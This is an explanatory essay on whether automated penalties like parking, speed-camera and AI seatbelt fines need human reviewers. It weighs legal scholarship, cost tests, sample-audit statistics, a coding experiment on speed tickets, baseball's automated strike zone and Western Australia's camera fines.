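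Citron also thinks that when courts apply *Mathews v. Eldridge*, they should weigh the cost of having an expert examine a program against the harm to everyone affected by a fault in it. A court that looks at only one person's case will find the cost absurd, but the same fault may have harmed thousands of people. Suppose an expert costs €20,000. Nobody would spend that on one €50 fine. If the expert finds a fault that has been producing 2,000 wrong fines a year, however, the cost is €10 for each wrong fine in the first year alone.

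This part of Citron's argument applies to small fines as well as to benefits, because a city that issues fines in bulk will repeat a coding error many times. But it gives little reason to keep a human reviewer. An audit trail could show a disabled driver that the software had relied on an expired permit record, while a reviewer who trusted the same record would have approved the fine.

### Agencies that give away their expertise

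On the usual American account, legislatures give agencies power because the world is too complicated for legislators to manage, and agencies can build up expertise and adapt as things change. The law professors Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that an agency gives up this justification when it hands decisions to software its officials do not understand, since Congress could buy the software itself.

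Supporters of human judgement take their leading example from Arkansas. Until 2016 the state had nurses assess how much home care disabled residents needed, and then it replaced their assessments with an algorithm. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because the person had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. The agency and its partners had also missed errors that the residents' side found, and officials and suppliers blamed each other.

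Calo and Citron acknowledge that they know of such cases because people sued, so these may be the worst systems in use, or only the ones that somebody managed to challenge. The cases also concern care, jobs and travel. A nurse who assesses a disabled person is using the expertise for which the agency exists, unlike somebody who confirms that a car was still in a bay at twenty past three. A parking authority needs expertise to decide where to put the bays, how long people may stay and whom to exempt, and its staff can go on making those choices while every fine is automated.

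The argument does apply to a parking authority that cannot explain how its contractor's software matches plates to permits. Employing reviewers would not solve that problem, however, because they could not explain the software either.

In the working paper that came before the article, Calo and Citron (2020) concede that automating menial tasks could free staff to deal with people individually. But they say agencies should buy a new tool "if and only if" it strengthens the agencies' claim to be better placed than the legislature to govern daily life. A city that moved its reviewers from photographs to drivers' letters would have a good case under that test. A city that simply kept the savings would probably fail it. The test seems too strict for a parking office, because taxpayers are entitled to cheaper administration if nobody is worse off.

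### Answering to a person

Unlike the previous arguments, the argument from dignity does not depend on humans making better decisions or on anyone understanding the decisions that machines make. Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, holds that in "all but the most trivial or routine cases" the state owes people a chance to explain themselves, a human decision, an explanation of it and an appeal. On this view, the person who decides should be able to feel what it would be like to go to prison or lose the benefits that pay for food.

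Pasquale draws on two other legal scholars, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that in a democracy, people who judge should themselves be open to judgement by the same process. They call this role-reversibility. A human judge can think "this could have been me", and the defendant can think the same about the judge. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that role-reversibility matters even if it makes no decision more accurate.

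The break-even test has no place for such a value, but it is easy to add one. Let D be what it is worth to each penalised person that a human considered the case. Unlike L, the harm of a wrongful fine, it counts for every driver, including those who really did overstay. Review then pays if

p·c·L + D > r + (1 − p)·w·G

The careless reviewer from the earlier example prevents €0.20 of harm per case and costs €0.50, so that reviewer is worth keeping if D is more than €0.30. Many people would surely pay that much for a human decision, but this reviewer only glances at each case. If Silva's 40 cars took three hours, each got four and a half minutes, which costs €2.25 at an invented wage of €30 an hour. Even if that much care catches half the errors and prevents €1.00 of harm, D has to exceed €1.25. Some drivers would gladly pay that, but others would rather have the money, particularly as a printed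 notice doesn't show how long anyone spent on the photograph.

Pasquale would object to letting drivers make that trade. He imagines a state that offers disabled people an extra $20 a month if they agree that software may end their benefits without appeal. A libertarian would let them sign, but Pasquale wants courts to refuse such deals even if the claimants would be better off on average. He argues that people in desperate need cannot weigh what they are giving up, and that once many have signed, officials may suspect that those who have not signed have something to hide.

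This is a serious objection to the idea that a sensible person would accept the risk of error in return for a cheaper system. It is much weaker for parking, because drivers are seldom desperate for lower administrative costs, and under a scheme with proper appeals they give up only the first human review of their case.

Pasquale's position on small fines is unclear. The exception for trivial and routine cases seems to cover them, and in later work Pasquale accepts automated judgement of a red-light video. But the 2021 chapter describes a robot that recognises a trespasser's face and immediately texts the person a fine, as an example of a mere imitation of justice. A fine's small size therefore does not establish that Pasquale would accept automating it.

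Pasquale cites *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), in which the US Supreme Court considered pupils whom schools had suspended for up to ten days. The Court held that a school must tell a pupil what the accusation is and, if the pupil denies it, explain the evidence and listen to the pupil's side, generally before sending the pupil home. The timing matters less for a fine, because a city can refund €50 but a school cannot give back missed days. The right itself still seems worth having for small penalties, but it is a right to a conversation, and a reviewer at a screen never has one with the driver.

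### Unequal mercy, written tolerances and hurried reviewers

The complaint that officials show mercy unevenly is strongest against the officials best placed to judge context. A warden who can see that a driver is unloading boxes can also see the driver's race, age and clothes. Seattle's photographs, which don't show faces, guard against this kind of bias but also give reviewers very little context to weigh.

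Citron suggests a way to keep discretion and still watch for bias. The software would list the factors an official should consider, and the official would have to enter reasons and the weight given to each factor. An auditor could then look for patterns. This is sensible for decisions about disability benefits, but for a €50 fine, filling in the form might take longer than making the decision.

A written grace period of, for example, ten minutes leaves no room for favouritism. Hartzog and colleagues would rather preserve some human choice than have to set principles of forgiveness "in stone". They have a point, because drivers soon treat a published tolerance as the new limit. But a fixed grace period is fair to drivers who were merely held up in a shop queue. A driver who returns after eleven minutes with an excellent excuse still needs an official to consider it on appeal.

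Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, lends some support to Huq's point that a hurried human shows little respect, observing that offices full of people can be "cold and sterile" too. Pasquale compares two court rulings on how much thought a decision needs. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), a US appeals court accepted immigration decisions by an official who had handled more than fifty cases in a day, at about ten minutes each. An Australian judge held that 43 minutes was too short for a minister to consider two cases with over 700 pages of material.

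Pasquale wants courts to insist on real thought from officials, but admits that officials who hardly think about a case will struggle to justify their own part in it, and that handing the work to cheaper software may then be proper. A reviewer who approves a camera fine in two seconds is hardly thinking about it. The dignity argument therefore supports either careful review or no human review at all, and for a €50 fine, careful review may cost more than the city is willing to spend.

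### What better AI changes

In 2015, Hartzog and colleagues could fairly say that machines were bad at context. They described computers as running fixed programs that always give the same output for the same input, and mentioned that IBM's question-answering system Watson had trouble with slang. The premise that machines are bad at context is much weaker in 2026, when a language model can read a driver's letter, compare it with the photographs and a hospital receipt, and draft a reasoned decision to cancel the fine.

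AI can consider a driver's explanation only once the driver has written in. When a scan car flags a vehicle, the driver has not yet heard about the fine, and even a more capable model could not detect the seizure from the same picture. Better AI could spot more of what is visible, such as an open van door and a stack of boxes. It would have a larger effect after the driver replies, as an alternative to the official who hears appeals.

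Defenders of human judgement want a person who could have decided otherwise and can be held to the reasons for the choice. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, which literally meets the conservation principle's requirement for indeterminacy, but a fine that depends on a random draw involves no such person.

The objection about who answers for the decision is therefore no weaker. A model may write a better explanation than a tired official, but it cannot lose its job or feel ashamed of a bad decision. Pasquale cites a warning from Joanna Bryson and two co-authors that companies could use robots with legal responsibilities as "liability shields", so that the blame falls on something nobody can punish. In Arkansas, people easily avoided blame without such robots.

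For a €50 fine, a city can meet much of the objection at little cost by naming on the notice an official who can cancel the fine and must give reasons to any driver who asks. That official need not have seen the case beforehand. People who hold the strictest form of the dignity argument will reply that a person should have taken responsibility before the state accused the driver of anything, and no error rate could settle that disagreement. But their position is much easier to defend for an accusation of benefit fraud than for one of staying twenty minutes too long in a parking bay.

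## The case for putting people on appeals and audits instead

People who hold the middle view agree that an official can answer for a fine without having seen the case beforehand. They accept full automation of small penalties, but would move some of the staff who used to approve photographs to appeals and the others to audits. The auditors would re-examine a sample of issued penalties to find out how many are wrong. Huq would also spend the money on audits, but distrusts the appeals that this view depends on.

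### Low-stakes and simple scenarios

Pasquale's 2025 essay responds to *Combatting the Code*, legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng's book about automated government decisions. Both writers take accountability literally to mean giving an account, so an official who does something to you should be able to tell you how and why it happened. Pasquale then limits that demand with two examples.

The first example is the red-light video, which is so simple that a short computer-generated description is enough to explain the ticket. In the second, someone applies online for a sport fishing licence. Fishing may matter a lot to the applicant, but a delay does little harm, so an explanation is less necessary.

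Pasquale accepts automation in these "low-stakes and simple scenarios" if people can appeal to a person who is reasonably close, in space and time, to the computer's decision.

This condition matters more for a parking fine than for the fishing licence, because a driver who is wrongly fined owes money, while an applicant who has to wait for a licence is no worse off than the day before. The stakes stay low only if the driver can quickly reach somebody with the power to cancel the fine.

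A person reviewing a case has to think about it. Pasquale discusses a plan in Nevada to have a Google AI system draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each ruling. Pasquale worries that busy referees will sign whatever sounds plausible, and cites experts who warned that a court might be unable to correct the result because it cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. He prefers the standard in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who was required to consider people's submissions but read only a summary of them. The judges held that the minister had to know what the submissions said.

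By that standard, a city gains nothing by moving its staff from photographs to appeals if they rubber-stamp the appeals instead. A Dutch member of parliament has already raised the issue, asking in written questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house, how far it was desirable to automate objections to parking fines.

An exception for small, simple penalties would cover an enormous number of cases. Pasquale calls low-stakes and simple scenarios "relatively rare", because most administrative actions need a rationale when officials take them. That may be true of kinds of decision, but it is not true of the number of decisions. *Evaluation of Speed Monitoring Systems* (2026), from the Maryland Office of Program Evaluation and Government Accountability, counted 2.5 million speed-camera citations in the state in fiscal 2025. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens estimates that Dutch scan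 cars lead to between 3 and 5 million fines a year.

### Why Green distrusts rules that require a reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Green uses "human oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision, which is the reviewer's job. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

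Green argues that none of these approaches offers reliable protection, partly because people are bad at the task, a claim based on experiments with reviewers. Green also objects to how such rules affect everyone else involved.

An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by putting any human anywhere in the process, and the cheapest way is to pay somebody to click "approve". Politicians and the public then feel safe because a person is checking, so they are less likely to ask whether the machine is good enough to use at all.

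Green finds this mistake in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about the score's errors, so it told judges to use their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is only useful if it changes some sentences, which is what worried the court.

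A reviewer can also take the blame for decisions made by people with more power. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible, because they chose to put such a system into use.

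In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, estimated that more than 10 per cent of parking fines from scan cars were wrong. A member of the Tweede Kamer asked whether such a high rate made compulsory human checks beforehand necessary. But a person already checks every car that the scan cars flag, usually from pictures, so those errors had got past a human reviewer. This supports Green's point about false security. It does not show that every kind of check is useless, and the authority thinks a warden at the scene helps.

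Green is almost as pessimistic about appeals. A right to human intervention after the decision puts the burden on people the system has already harmed. Many of them do not know about the right or lack the means to use it, and the harm can continue while they wait. Green adds that the official who reviews the case may well replace the algorithm's decision with a worse one.

Pasquale considers it legitimate to automate a small, simple decision if people can reach a human about it. Green, however, thinks the agency should have to justify the system before it fines anybody, and would not accept a right of appeal as a substitute.

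Green's worry about bad overrides applies poorly to fines. It comes from research on people who second-guess an algorithm's advice, mostly predictions, whereas an official hearing a parking appeal may have a receipt that was not in the system's data. The worry about burdens applies much better, and how much it matters depends on how many wrongly fined drivers appeal. Even an excellent appeals office does not help someone who pays €50 to avoid the trouble of appealing. A city should therefore keep appeals but not treat a low number of successful ones as proof that the system works.

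### Approval before the first fine

Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report explaining why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. Green argues that some uses, such as police facial recognition, may be unacceptable however accurate the system is. For other uses, the agency has to establish how much discretion the decision needs and whether tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes.

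Green accepts that a decision can be "primarily or solely" algorithmic if it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. Too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. If the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green's default is to leave the decision to people, even when it needs little discretion.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants a human reviewer has to show that reviewers help. Green suggests testing the arrangement on laypeople in a laboratory, then on the staff who would do the job, and monitoring it after launch. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which requires a city to explain why it wants to remove a reviewer.

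In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a local model. A 2018 ordinance there requires city departments to get council approval before using surveillance technology.

Green intends the process for decisions above some threshold of stakes, which parking fines might not meet. The process should probably cover them anyway, because one report can cover a million fines and adds very little to the cost of each. Maryland already requires part of the process for speed cameras. Under the state law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 21-809*, a local government can use the cameras only after its governing body gives notice, holds a public hearing and passes a local law. That gives residents a say, but a hearing is a poor test of accuracy unless somebody brings evidence about errors.

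Approval before launch can stop a bad system, but a good one may get worse afterwards, for example when a permit register goes out of date or the supplier updates the software. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes requiring an agency to go through a new legal process if an update amounts to changing the rule that the system applies. Caputo also wants American courts to adopt "deference to audit", under which they would check whether an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Agencies can often reuse one evaluation for many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions, whereas the cost of a human reviewer rises with every case.

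### How a sample audit works

An auditor first needs to know which error rate to measure. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases checked that the system wrongly penalises. The false discovery rate is the share of issued penalties that are wrong:

false discovery rate = wrong penalties ÷ all penalties issued

The share of paid-up drivers who are wrongly fined (the false positive rate) can be much lower than the share of fines that are wrong (the false discovery rate). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives an example in which 1,000 scans lead to 11 fines, two of them wrong. Nearly all the other cars had paid, so the false positive rate is only 0.2 per cent, which makes the system look almost perfect. But the false discovery rate is about 18 per cent (the authority, which projects the example to the whole country, gives 15 per cent).

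In the example, one driver objects and wins, while the other never objects. The authority had to assume that drivers like the second exist, because no municipality records wrong fines that nobody challenged. It concludes that a municipality can find out how many such fines there are only by checking a sample of fines afterwards.

Auditors list every penalty issued in a period and draw cases at random. If they picked only the cases that looked doubtful, the result would not apply to the rest. They then re-examine each case with more information than the machine had, because an auditor who looks only at the original photograph will miss that a driver was unloading, just as the scan car did. They might check the payment records again in case a payment arrived late, look at the permit file and the street signs, and ask the driver what happened.

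The number of cases depends mainly on how precise the answer has to be. If p is the expected share of wrong penalties and e is the margin of error, the usual formula for 95 per cent confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

If auditors expect errors in 5 per cent of cases and want to estimate the true rate to within one percentage point, they need to check about 1,825 cases (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01²). About 95 in every 100 samples of that size would give an estimate within that margin. At three minutes a case, one audit takes about 91 hours.

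| Expected share wrong | Margin of error | Cases to check | Hours at three minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1 point | 753 | 38 |
| 5% | 2 points | 457 | 23 |
| 5% | 1 point | 1,825 | 91 |
| 5% | half a point | 7,300 | 365 |
| 10% | 1 point | 3,458 | 173 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of fines that must be checked. The total number issued hardly matters once it is large, so a city that issues 5 million needs about the same sample as one that issues 100,000. A town that issues 5,000 a year would still have to check over 1,300 of them, more than a quarter, for a one-point margin. It might do better to accept a wider margin or share an audit with its neighbours.

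The invented city from the break-even test flags a million cases a year and pays reviewers €500,000 to check them. At €30 an hour, that pays for nearly 16,700 hours, or one minute per case. The audit costs about €2,740 at three minutes per case. Three minutes is optimistic if auditors have to contact drivers, but at half an hour per case the audit still costs only about €27,400.

The city could then spend the remaining €470,000 or so on appeals. If drivers appealed two in every eleven fines, as in the Dutch example, the money would pay for only about five extra minutes per appeal. But a reviewer should correct more mistakes in five minutes with the driver's explanation and receipt than in one minute with a photograph.

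### When the city should stop

An audit protects drivers only if a bad result leads to action. The city can set a limit in advance, such as a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, and suspend full automation if the system exceeds it. Staff would then go back to reviewing every case, or the city would stop issuing fines until it had fixed the fault.

But a sample gives only a range for the true share of wrong fines, so the city also has to decide what to do when that range includes its limit. With a 5 per cent limit and 1,825 cases, a cautious city would continue only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lay below the limit, which allows at most 74 wrong fines in the sample. A lenient city would stop only if the whole interval lay above the limit, which takes at least 112. If the sample contained 75 to 111 wrong fines, the cautious city would stop and the lenient one would continue.

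The cautious rule is fairer, because the city chose the system and can pay for a larger sample if it wants a clearer answer. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a similar rule for fraud checks. In one example, 6,643 audited cases contained 85 errors, or about 1.3 per cent. Allowing for chance raised the figure to 1.906 per cent, just under the declared limit of 2 per cent, so the software could approve cases by itself but not block them. People still reviewed about a quarter of that period's cases. The method also records the age of the evidence, which averaged 15 days in the example. Age matters because a city may have changed its software since the audit.

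Maryland's speed-camera law sets an error limit, although the state also keeps a reviewer. According to Counsel Stack's text of the law, a contractor owes damages if more than 5 per cent of the violations it submits in a year are erroneous. It must pay at least half the fine for each erroneous violation, plus any refunds. A local government may also cancel the agreement if errors exceed a threshold set in the contract. The law counts only technical faults within the contractor's control, such as a wrongly measured speed or a plate that doesn't match the car, so a driver's good excuse does not count as an error.

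The same law requires each local government to appoint an official who will review a driver's citation on request and cancel it if it is erroneous. The official cannot work for the contractor or have taken part in any earlier review of camera citations. Dutch practice is looser. Six of the nine municipalities in a table by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens outsource both the parking checks and the handling of objections, sometimes to a single company. Drivers then appeal to the company that issued the fine, which only weakly meets Pasquale's condition.

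### Audits that nobody reads

An audit achieves little if the city keeps it quiet, as Baltimore did. According to CityLab (2014), officials there had claimed that the speed cameras' error rate was 0.25 per cent. A consultant then examined tickets that 37 cameras had issued on one random day in 2012. Over 10 per cent were wrong and another 26 per cent were questionable, according to WORLD's *Speed trap flap snares Baltimore officials*. The city issued about 700,000 tickets at $40 each that fiscal year, so if that day was typical, about 70,000 of them, worth $2.8 million, were wrong.

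One day is a weak basis for that estimate, because a camera that was faulty that day would distort it, and tickets drawn from the whole year would have been better. But the result was alarming enough to act on when the city received it in April 2013. Techdirt's *Secret Audit Of Baltimore's Speed Cams* (2014) reports that officials refused calls from council members to release it. The public learned of it through a leak. Later in 2014, the Maryland General Assembly's *HB929* (2014) required the state's police training commission to publish an annual report on every local speed-camera programme.

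Auditors also need access to the records. When the Maryland Office of Program Evaluation and Government Accountability asked for detailed data for its 2026 evaluation, it found that the suppliers usually held the data. Collecting it took months, and one jurisdiction could provide none because of a contract dispute. Any city that plans to rely on audits should make sure its contract guarantees access to the data before it dismisses any reviewers.

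A sample of issued fines also misses offenders whom the system wrongly let off. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program* found errors in 11.7 per cent of a sample of speeding events that the contractor had rejected. The transport department had not been checking those rejections. Letting an offender off is less serious than fining an innocent driver, but a city that wants to know whether it enforces the rule evenly needs to sample rejected events as well as issued fines.

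Audits also need follow-up. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *Traffic Camera Safety Program Follow-up* (2026) reviewed the office's earlier recommendations and found that the police now issued almost all citations within the legal time limit. Audits of any kind are still uncommon in Dutch parking enforcement, where only one municipality told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it had carried out internal and external audits of its scan cars.

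### Drivers outside the sample

If a city issues a million fines and 5 per cent are wrong, 50,000 drivers are wrongly fined. An audit that samples 1,825 fines will include about 90 of those drivers. The city can refund them, but the audit does not directly help the others.

An audit can indirectly help people who haven't appealed if the errors it finds share a cause that the city can search for. Suppose the auditors find that the payment register was offline for an hour one afternoon. The city can then recheck every fine from that hour and send refunds without waiting for anyone to appeal. It can also prevent a repeat by running a second check on payments overnight, as some Dutch parking companies do.

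An acceptable overall error rate can also hide a very high rate within a small group. If 1 per cent of fines go to disabled drivers with valid permits, a sample of 1,825 will contain about 18 of them. Half of those fines could be wrong and the overall error rate would rise by only half a percentage point. A city that suspects such a problem has to draw a separate, larger sample from that group. It can also use a circuit breaker, an automatic limit that stops further penalties against one vehicle and refers the case to a person, to keep an undiscovered error from producing repeated fines.

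Errors without a common cause are harder to repair. A driver who was lawfully unloading boxes when the scan car passed has a good case on appeal, but the city has no record of the unloading, so it can't search for such cases itself. If that driver pays without appealing, they won't get the money back. The city can use the audit to estimate how many such drivers there are, but not to identify them.

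## Are the rules as mechanical as they look?

Every argument for removing the reviewer depends on having a rule that can be applied without judgement, and a parking rule with an exception for unloading may not be one. Speed limits seem to fit that description better, since the machine only has to compare two numbers. In 2013 four American academics tested whether even that comparison requires judgement.

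### Fifty-two programs for one commute

Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti, Woodrow Hartzog and John Nelson, who later proposed the conservation principle, gave 52 programmers the record of one car's commute and asked each to write a program to count the speeding violations and issue mock tickets. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes their paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US Military Academy at West Point. The speeds came from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer, and a second file gave the speed limit along the route. The students had two weeks and worked separately.

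The professors told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They gave another a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed for accuracy, and a spoken briefing to clarify it. Robohub describes a choice between coding the letter of the law, so that every violation brings a ticket, and coding its intent, which tolerates minor violations.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that students given the same speeds and speed limits wrote programs that issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Students who had coded the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

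Much of the spread came from choices that the speed limit leaves open. The students had to decide how far over the limit a driver may go before it counts as an offence, and whether a long stretch of speeding is one offence or hundreds. They could also make the offence more serious the longer it lasted. Hills made the task harder because the car sometimes exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to that speed.

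A hypothetical drive shows how much these choices matter. A car records its speed once a second on a road with a 50 mph limit. It goes down a long hill at 52 mph for five minutes. Some miles later, it travels at 58 mph for a minute, slows to 49 for three seconds behind a lorry, then returns to 58 for another minute.

| What the program counts | Tickets |
| --- | --- |
| Every reading over 50 | 420 |
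| Every unbroken spell over 50 | 3 |
| The same, but a dip of under ten seconds does not end a spell | 2 |
| The same, after subtracting 2 mph for sensor error | 1 |
| The same, with a 10 mph tolerance instead | 0 |

None of these programs gets the arithmetic wrong, and a lawyer could make a respectable case for all of them except perhaps the first.

The experiment is weaker evidence against automation than it may appear. The students had no legal training, and their tickets were imaginary. The spread in their results shows what happens when nobody with authority answers the open questions, but those questions may still have answers. Shay and her co-authors thought a careful specification and rigorous testing could reduce the spread.

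The students' own opinion of their programs is harder to explain away. When the professors asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by those programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

### A strike zone that differs from the rulebook

Major League Baseball had far more time and money than the students, and its rulebook precisely defines the rule it wanted to automate, but automating it still took seven years. For *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) traced the process by interviewing seven league executives and eleven fans, attending games and reading documents.

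In baseball, if a batter does not swing at a pitcher's throw, the umpire calls a strike when any part of the ball passed through the strike zone and a "ball" when none did. The strike zone is an invisible box above a plate on the ground. Under the rulebook, its top is midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the trousers, and its bottom is just below the kneecap. Both heights depend on how the batter stands when ready to swing.

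The league's system tracks the ball with twelve high-speed cameras, and league officials put its median error at 0.17 inches. But it enforces a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, from 27 per cent to 53.5 per cent of the batter's standing height, instead of the zone in the rulebook.

The league replaced stance with height because the cameras could not measure stance reliably. For example, the tracking system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder. The league chose the percentages partly for entertainment. It wanted batters to hit more balls into play, so it tried different zones. When it shrank the zone to reduce strikeouts, more batters walked. The final setting reduced strikeouts slightly.

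The most instructive change was from a box to a rectangle. In 2019 the league programmed the strike zone as the three-dimensional box in the rulebook, and players complained about curveballs. A curveball can drop steeply enough to clip a corner of the box, which makes it a strike by rule, but umpires usually call that pitch a ball. One executive recalled umpires warning that if they called such pitches strikes, the dugouts would "go crazy" and nobody would believe the system. The league flattened the zone into a rectangle, and later moved it from the front of the plate to the middle, to match the calls players were used to.

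So the league had a program that followed the text, tried it in real games and rejected it. Wang and colleagues conclude that an enforcement technology should count as the rule itself rather than an approximation of it. That fairly describes a batter's experience but goes too far for fines, because a driver fined by a camera for doing 48 in a 50 zone could cite the statute in court and win, however the software was set.

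Wang and colleagues compare the strike zone with speed cameras, many of which don't trigger a fine until a driver is several miles an hour over the limit. Authorities leave this gap partly because of calibration error and partly because officers seldom write a ticket for one mile an hour over. The comparison is a good one, but any change to the strike zone helps one team at the other's expense, while a tolerance on a speed camera only spares drivers a fine.

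The league did not let the machine make every call, either. From the 2026 season, umpires judge each pitch, and a team can challenge calls until it has lost two challenges. The machine's ruling on a challenge is final. In a 2024 survey, only 8 per cent of players and coaches and 23 per cent of fans preferred full automation. Part of the reason is that fans admire catchers who can make a bad pitch look like a strike, a consideration that does not apply to parking enforcement.

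### Where judgement hides

The students and the league both had to translate a written rule into code, and whoever does that decides whatever the text left open.

A rule that looks mechanical can also require judgement if it has exceptions that the sensor does not record, such as a delivery in progress or a disabled person's card on the dashboard. A third kind of judgement arises when software has to infer from an image whether the driver did what the rule forbids. The table compares five common rules.

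| Rule | Translation | Exceptions missing from the record | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed limit | Tolerance; where one offence ends | Emergencies | Very little with a calibrated sensor |
| Red light | Grace period | Making way for an ambulance | Very little with two timed photographs |
| Paid parking | Minutes of grace; when a stop becomes parking | Loading; a disabled person's card | Reading the plate |
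| Phone ban | What counts as holding or using | Possibly an emergency call | Telling a phone from another object |
| Seat belt | What counts as wearing it properly; who is liable for a passenger | Medical exemptions; what the driver knew | Finding the strap in the picture |

Even a speed limit can depend on conditions that a speed sensor doesn't measure. Chicago put cameras where speeding carried a higher penalty to protect children. Slashdot's *Chicago Sends More Than 100,000 "Bogus" Camera-Based Speeding Tickets* summarises a Chicago Tribune analysis that found well over 100,000 of the tickets questionable. The city issued many without evidence that children were present, and others for speeding beside a closed park. The cameras may have measured every speed correctly, but the rule also depended on whether children were present or the park was open.

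New equipment can make enforcement of a rule depend on inference when it did not before. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) describes phone software that infers a vehicle's speed and identifies the vehicle for automated reporting. The speed limit is unchanged, but the evidence is now an estimate, and somebody has to establish how accurate it is in rain or at dusk.

Parking rules can be drafted so that enforcing them takes no judgement, but using a sensor can make judgement necessary again. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* notes that it is illegal to park in a disabled bay without a permit, regardless of the driver's health. This is sensible because a warden can look for a card and does not have to judge how well somebody walks. A scan car, however, looks up number plates. If the card is issued to a person rather than a car, it may be in a friend's car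 today, and the register will not show that. Loading is even harder to check because it is an activity that no card records. Such gaps probably help explain why the Dutch data protection authority thinks more than a tenth of scan-car fines are wrong.

For phones, the main difficulty is inferring from an image what an object is. Collis (2026) reports in *'Prove it'* that legal experts are concerned the cameras can misidentify other objects as phones.

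These five are among the easier rules. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), on programming cars to obey traffic law, notes that legislators wrote road rules for human readers and used vague terms that are hard to formalise. Legal philosophers have argued since 1958 about "no vehicles in the park", a rule that sounds as plain as any of these. Lon Fuller and H. L. A. Hart disagreed over whether its meaning depends on its purpose. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) discusses a truck that serves as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense but poses none of the risks the rule is meant to prevent, so a camera at the gate could correctly identify it as a vehicle and still be wrong to penalise it.

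### Seat belts in Western Australia

Western Australia's seat-belt fines had problems with both translation and missing exceptions. The state's new cameras use AI to detect drivers with phones and people not wearing a seat belt properly. According to a WA Government fact sheet, drivers received only cautions for the first eight months, and fines and demerit points began on 8 October 2025. Police then issued about 31,000 notices in a month, according to disassociated's *AI powered traffic cameras enforce road laws with an iron fist* (2026), which quotes the Australian Broadcasting Corporation.

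One notice concerned an 11-year-old girl who had slipped an arm out of her seatbelt more than two hours into the drive home from a family holiday. The state holds drivers liable for their passengers, and ABC News (2026) found that it had fined drivers over the belts of young children and neurodivergent passengers. These penalties are not low stakes. *Heavy handed AI seatbelt fines overturned in WA amid wave of appeals*, from 4X4 Australia, gives the minimum fine as A$550, and Kirk's *Drivers lose licences after AI road safety cameras detect passengers* reports that some drivers also lost their licences because of what passengers had done.

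In the girl's case, the software seems to have been right that her arm was out of the belt. The dispute was about whether her mother should be fined for it, which a photograph does little to settle. WhichCar reports that police dropped hundreds of seat-belt fines because they had trouble proving that the drivers knew their passengers were not properly belted. Applying the rule therefore involved judging what the driver knew, as well as how the belt was worn.

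The students' question of whether to count one offence or many also arose with real fines. In WAtoday's *WA Drivers Vent Frustrations as New AI Traffic Cameras Detect Costly Mistakes* (2026), a driver said that seven fines had arrived in one day for wearing the seatbelt under an arm. Whitby, a minister in the state government, said in AAP's *AI camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* that the state had waived some fines where people received several on one day for the same offence. Officials were still deciding case by case what the designers could have settled before the first fine.

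A couple complained about A$2,200 in seatbelt fines involving a medical exemption that the camera could not take into account (Leach, 2026, *Couple Slapped with $2,200 Penalty in Back-to-Back Seatbelt Fines by AI Cameras*).

By April 2026 the state had issued 53,890 of these infringements and had cancelled 60 per cent of those it reviewed, according to WhichCar's *Majority of AI Seatbelt Fines Overturned in Western Australia* (2026). Drivers with a good excuse are more likely to ask for a review, so this does not mean that 60 per cent of all the fines were wrong. Still, the rate suggests that good excuses were common enough to plan for.

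This enforcement was only partly automated. Astor Legal's *How to Challenge an AI Traffic Camera Fine in Australia* explains that the software passes flagged images to a human reviewer, who has to be satisfied that an offence occurred before a fine goes out. But the reviewer had only the images, which showed neither a medical certificate nor the driver's state of mind.

### Deciding once, in public

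Supporters of automation can accept all this and still think that officials should make these judgements when they write the rules. A council could decide that a spell of speeding counts as one offence, that slowing below the limit for less than ten seconds does not end it, and that speeds below 54 mph do not count in a 50 mph zone. It could publish those decisions and have the computer apply them to everybody. Drivers would then know what counts as an offence, which they do not when each officer keeps a private threshold.

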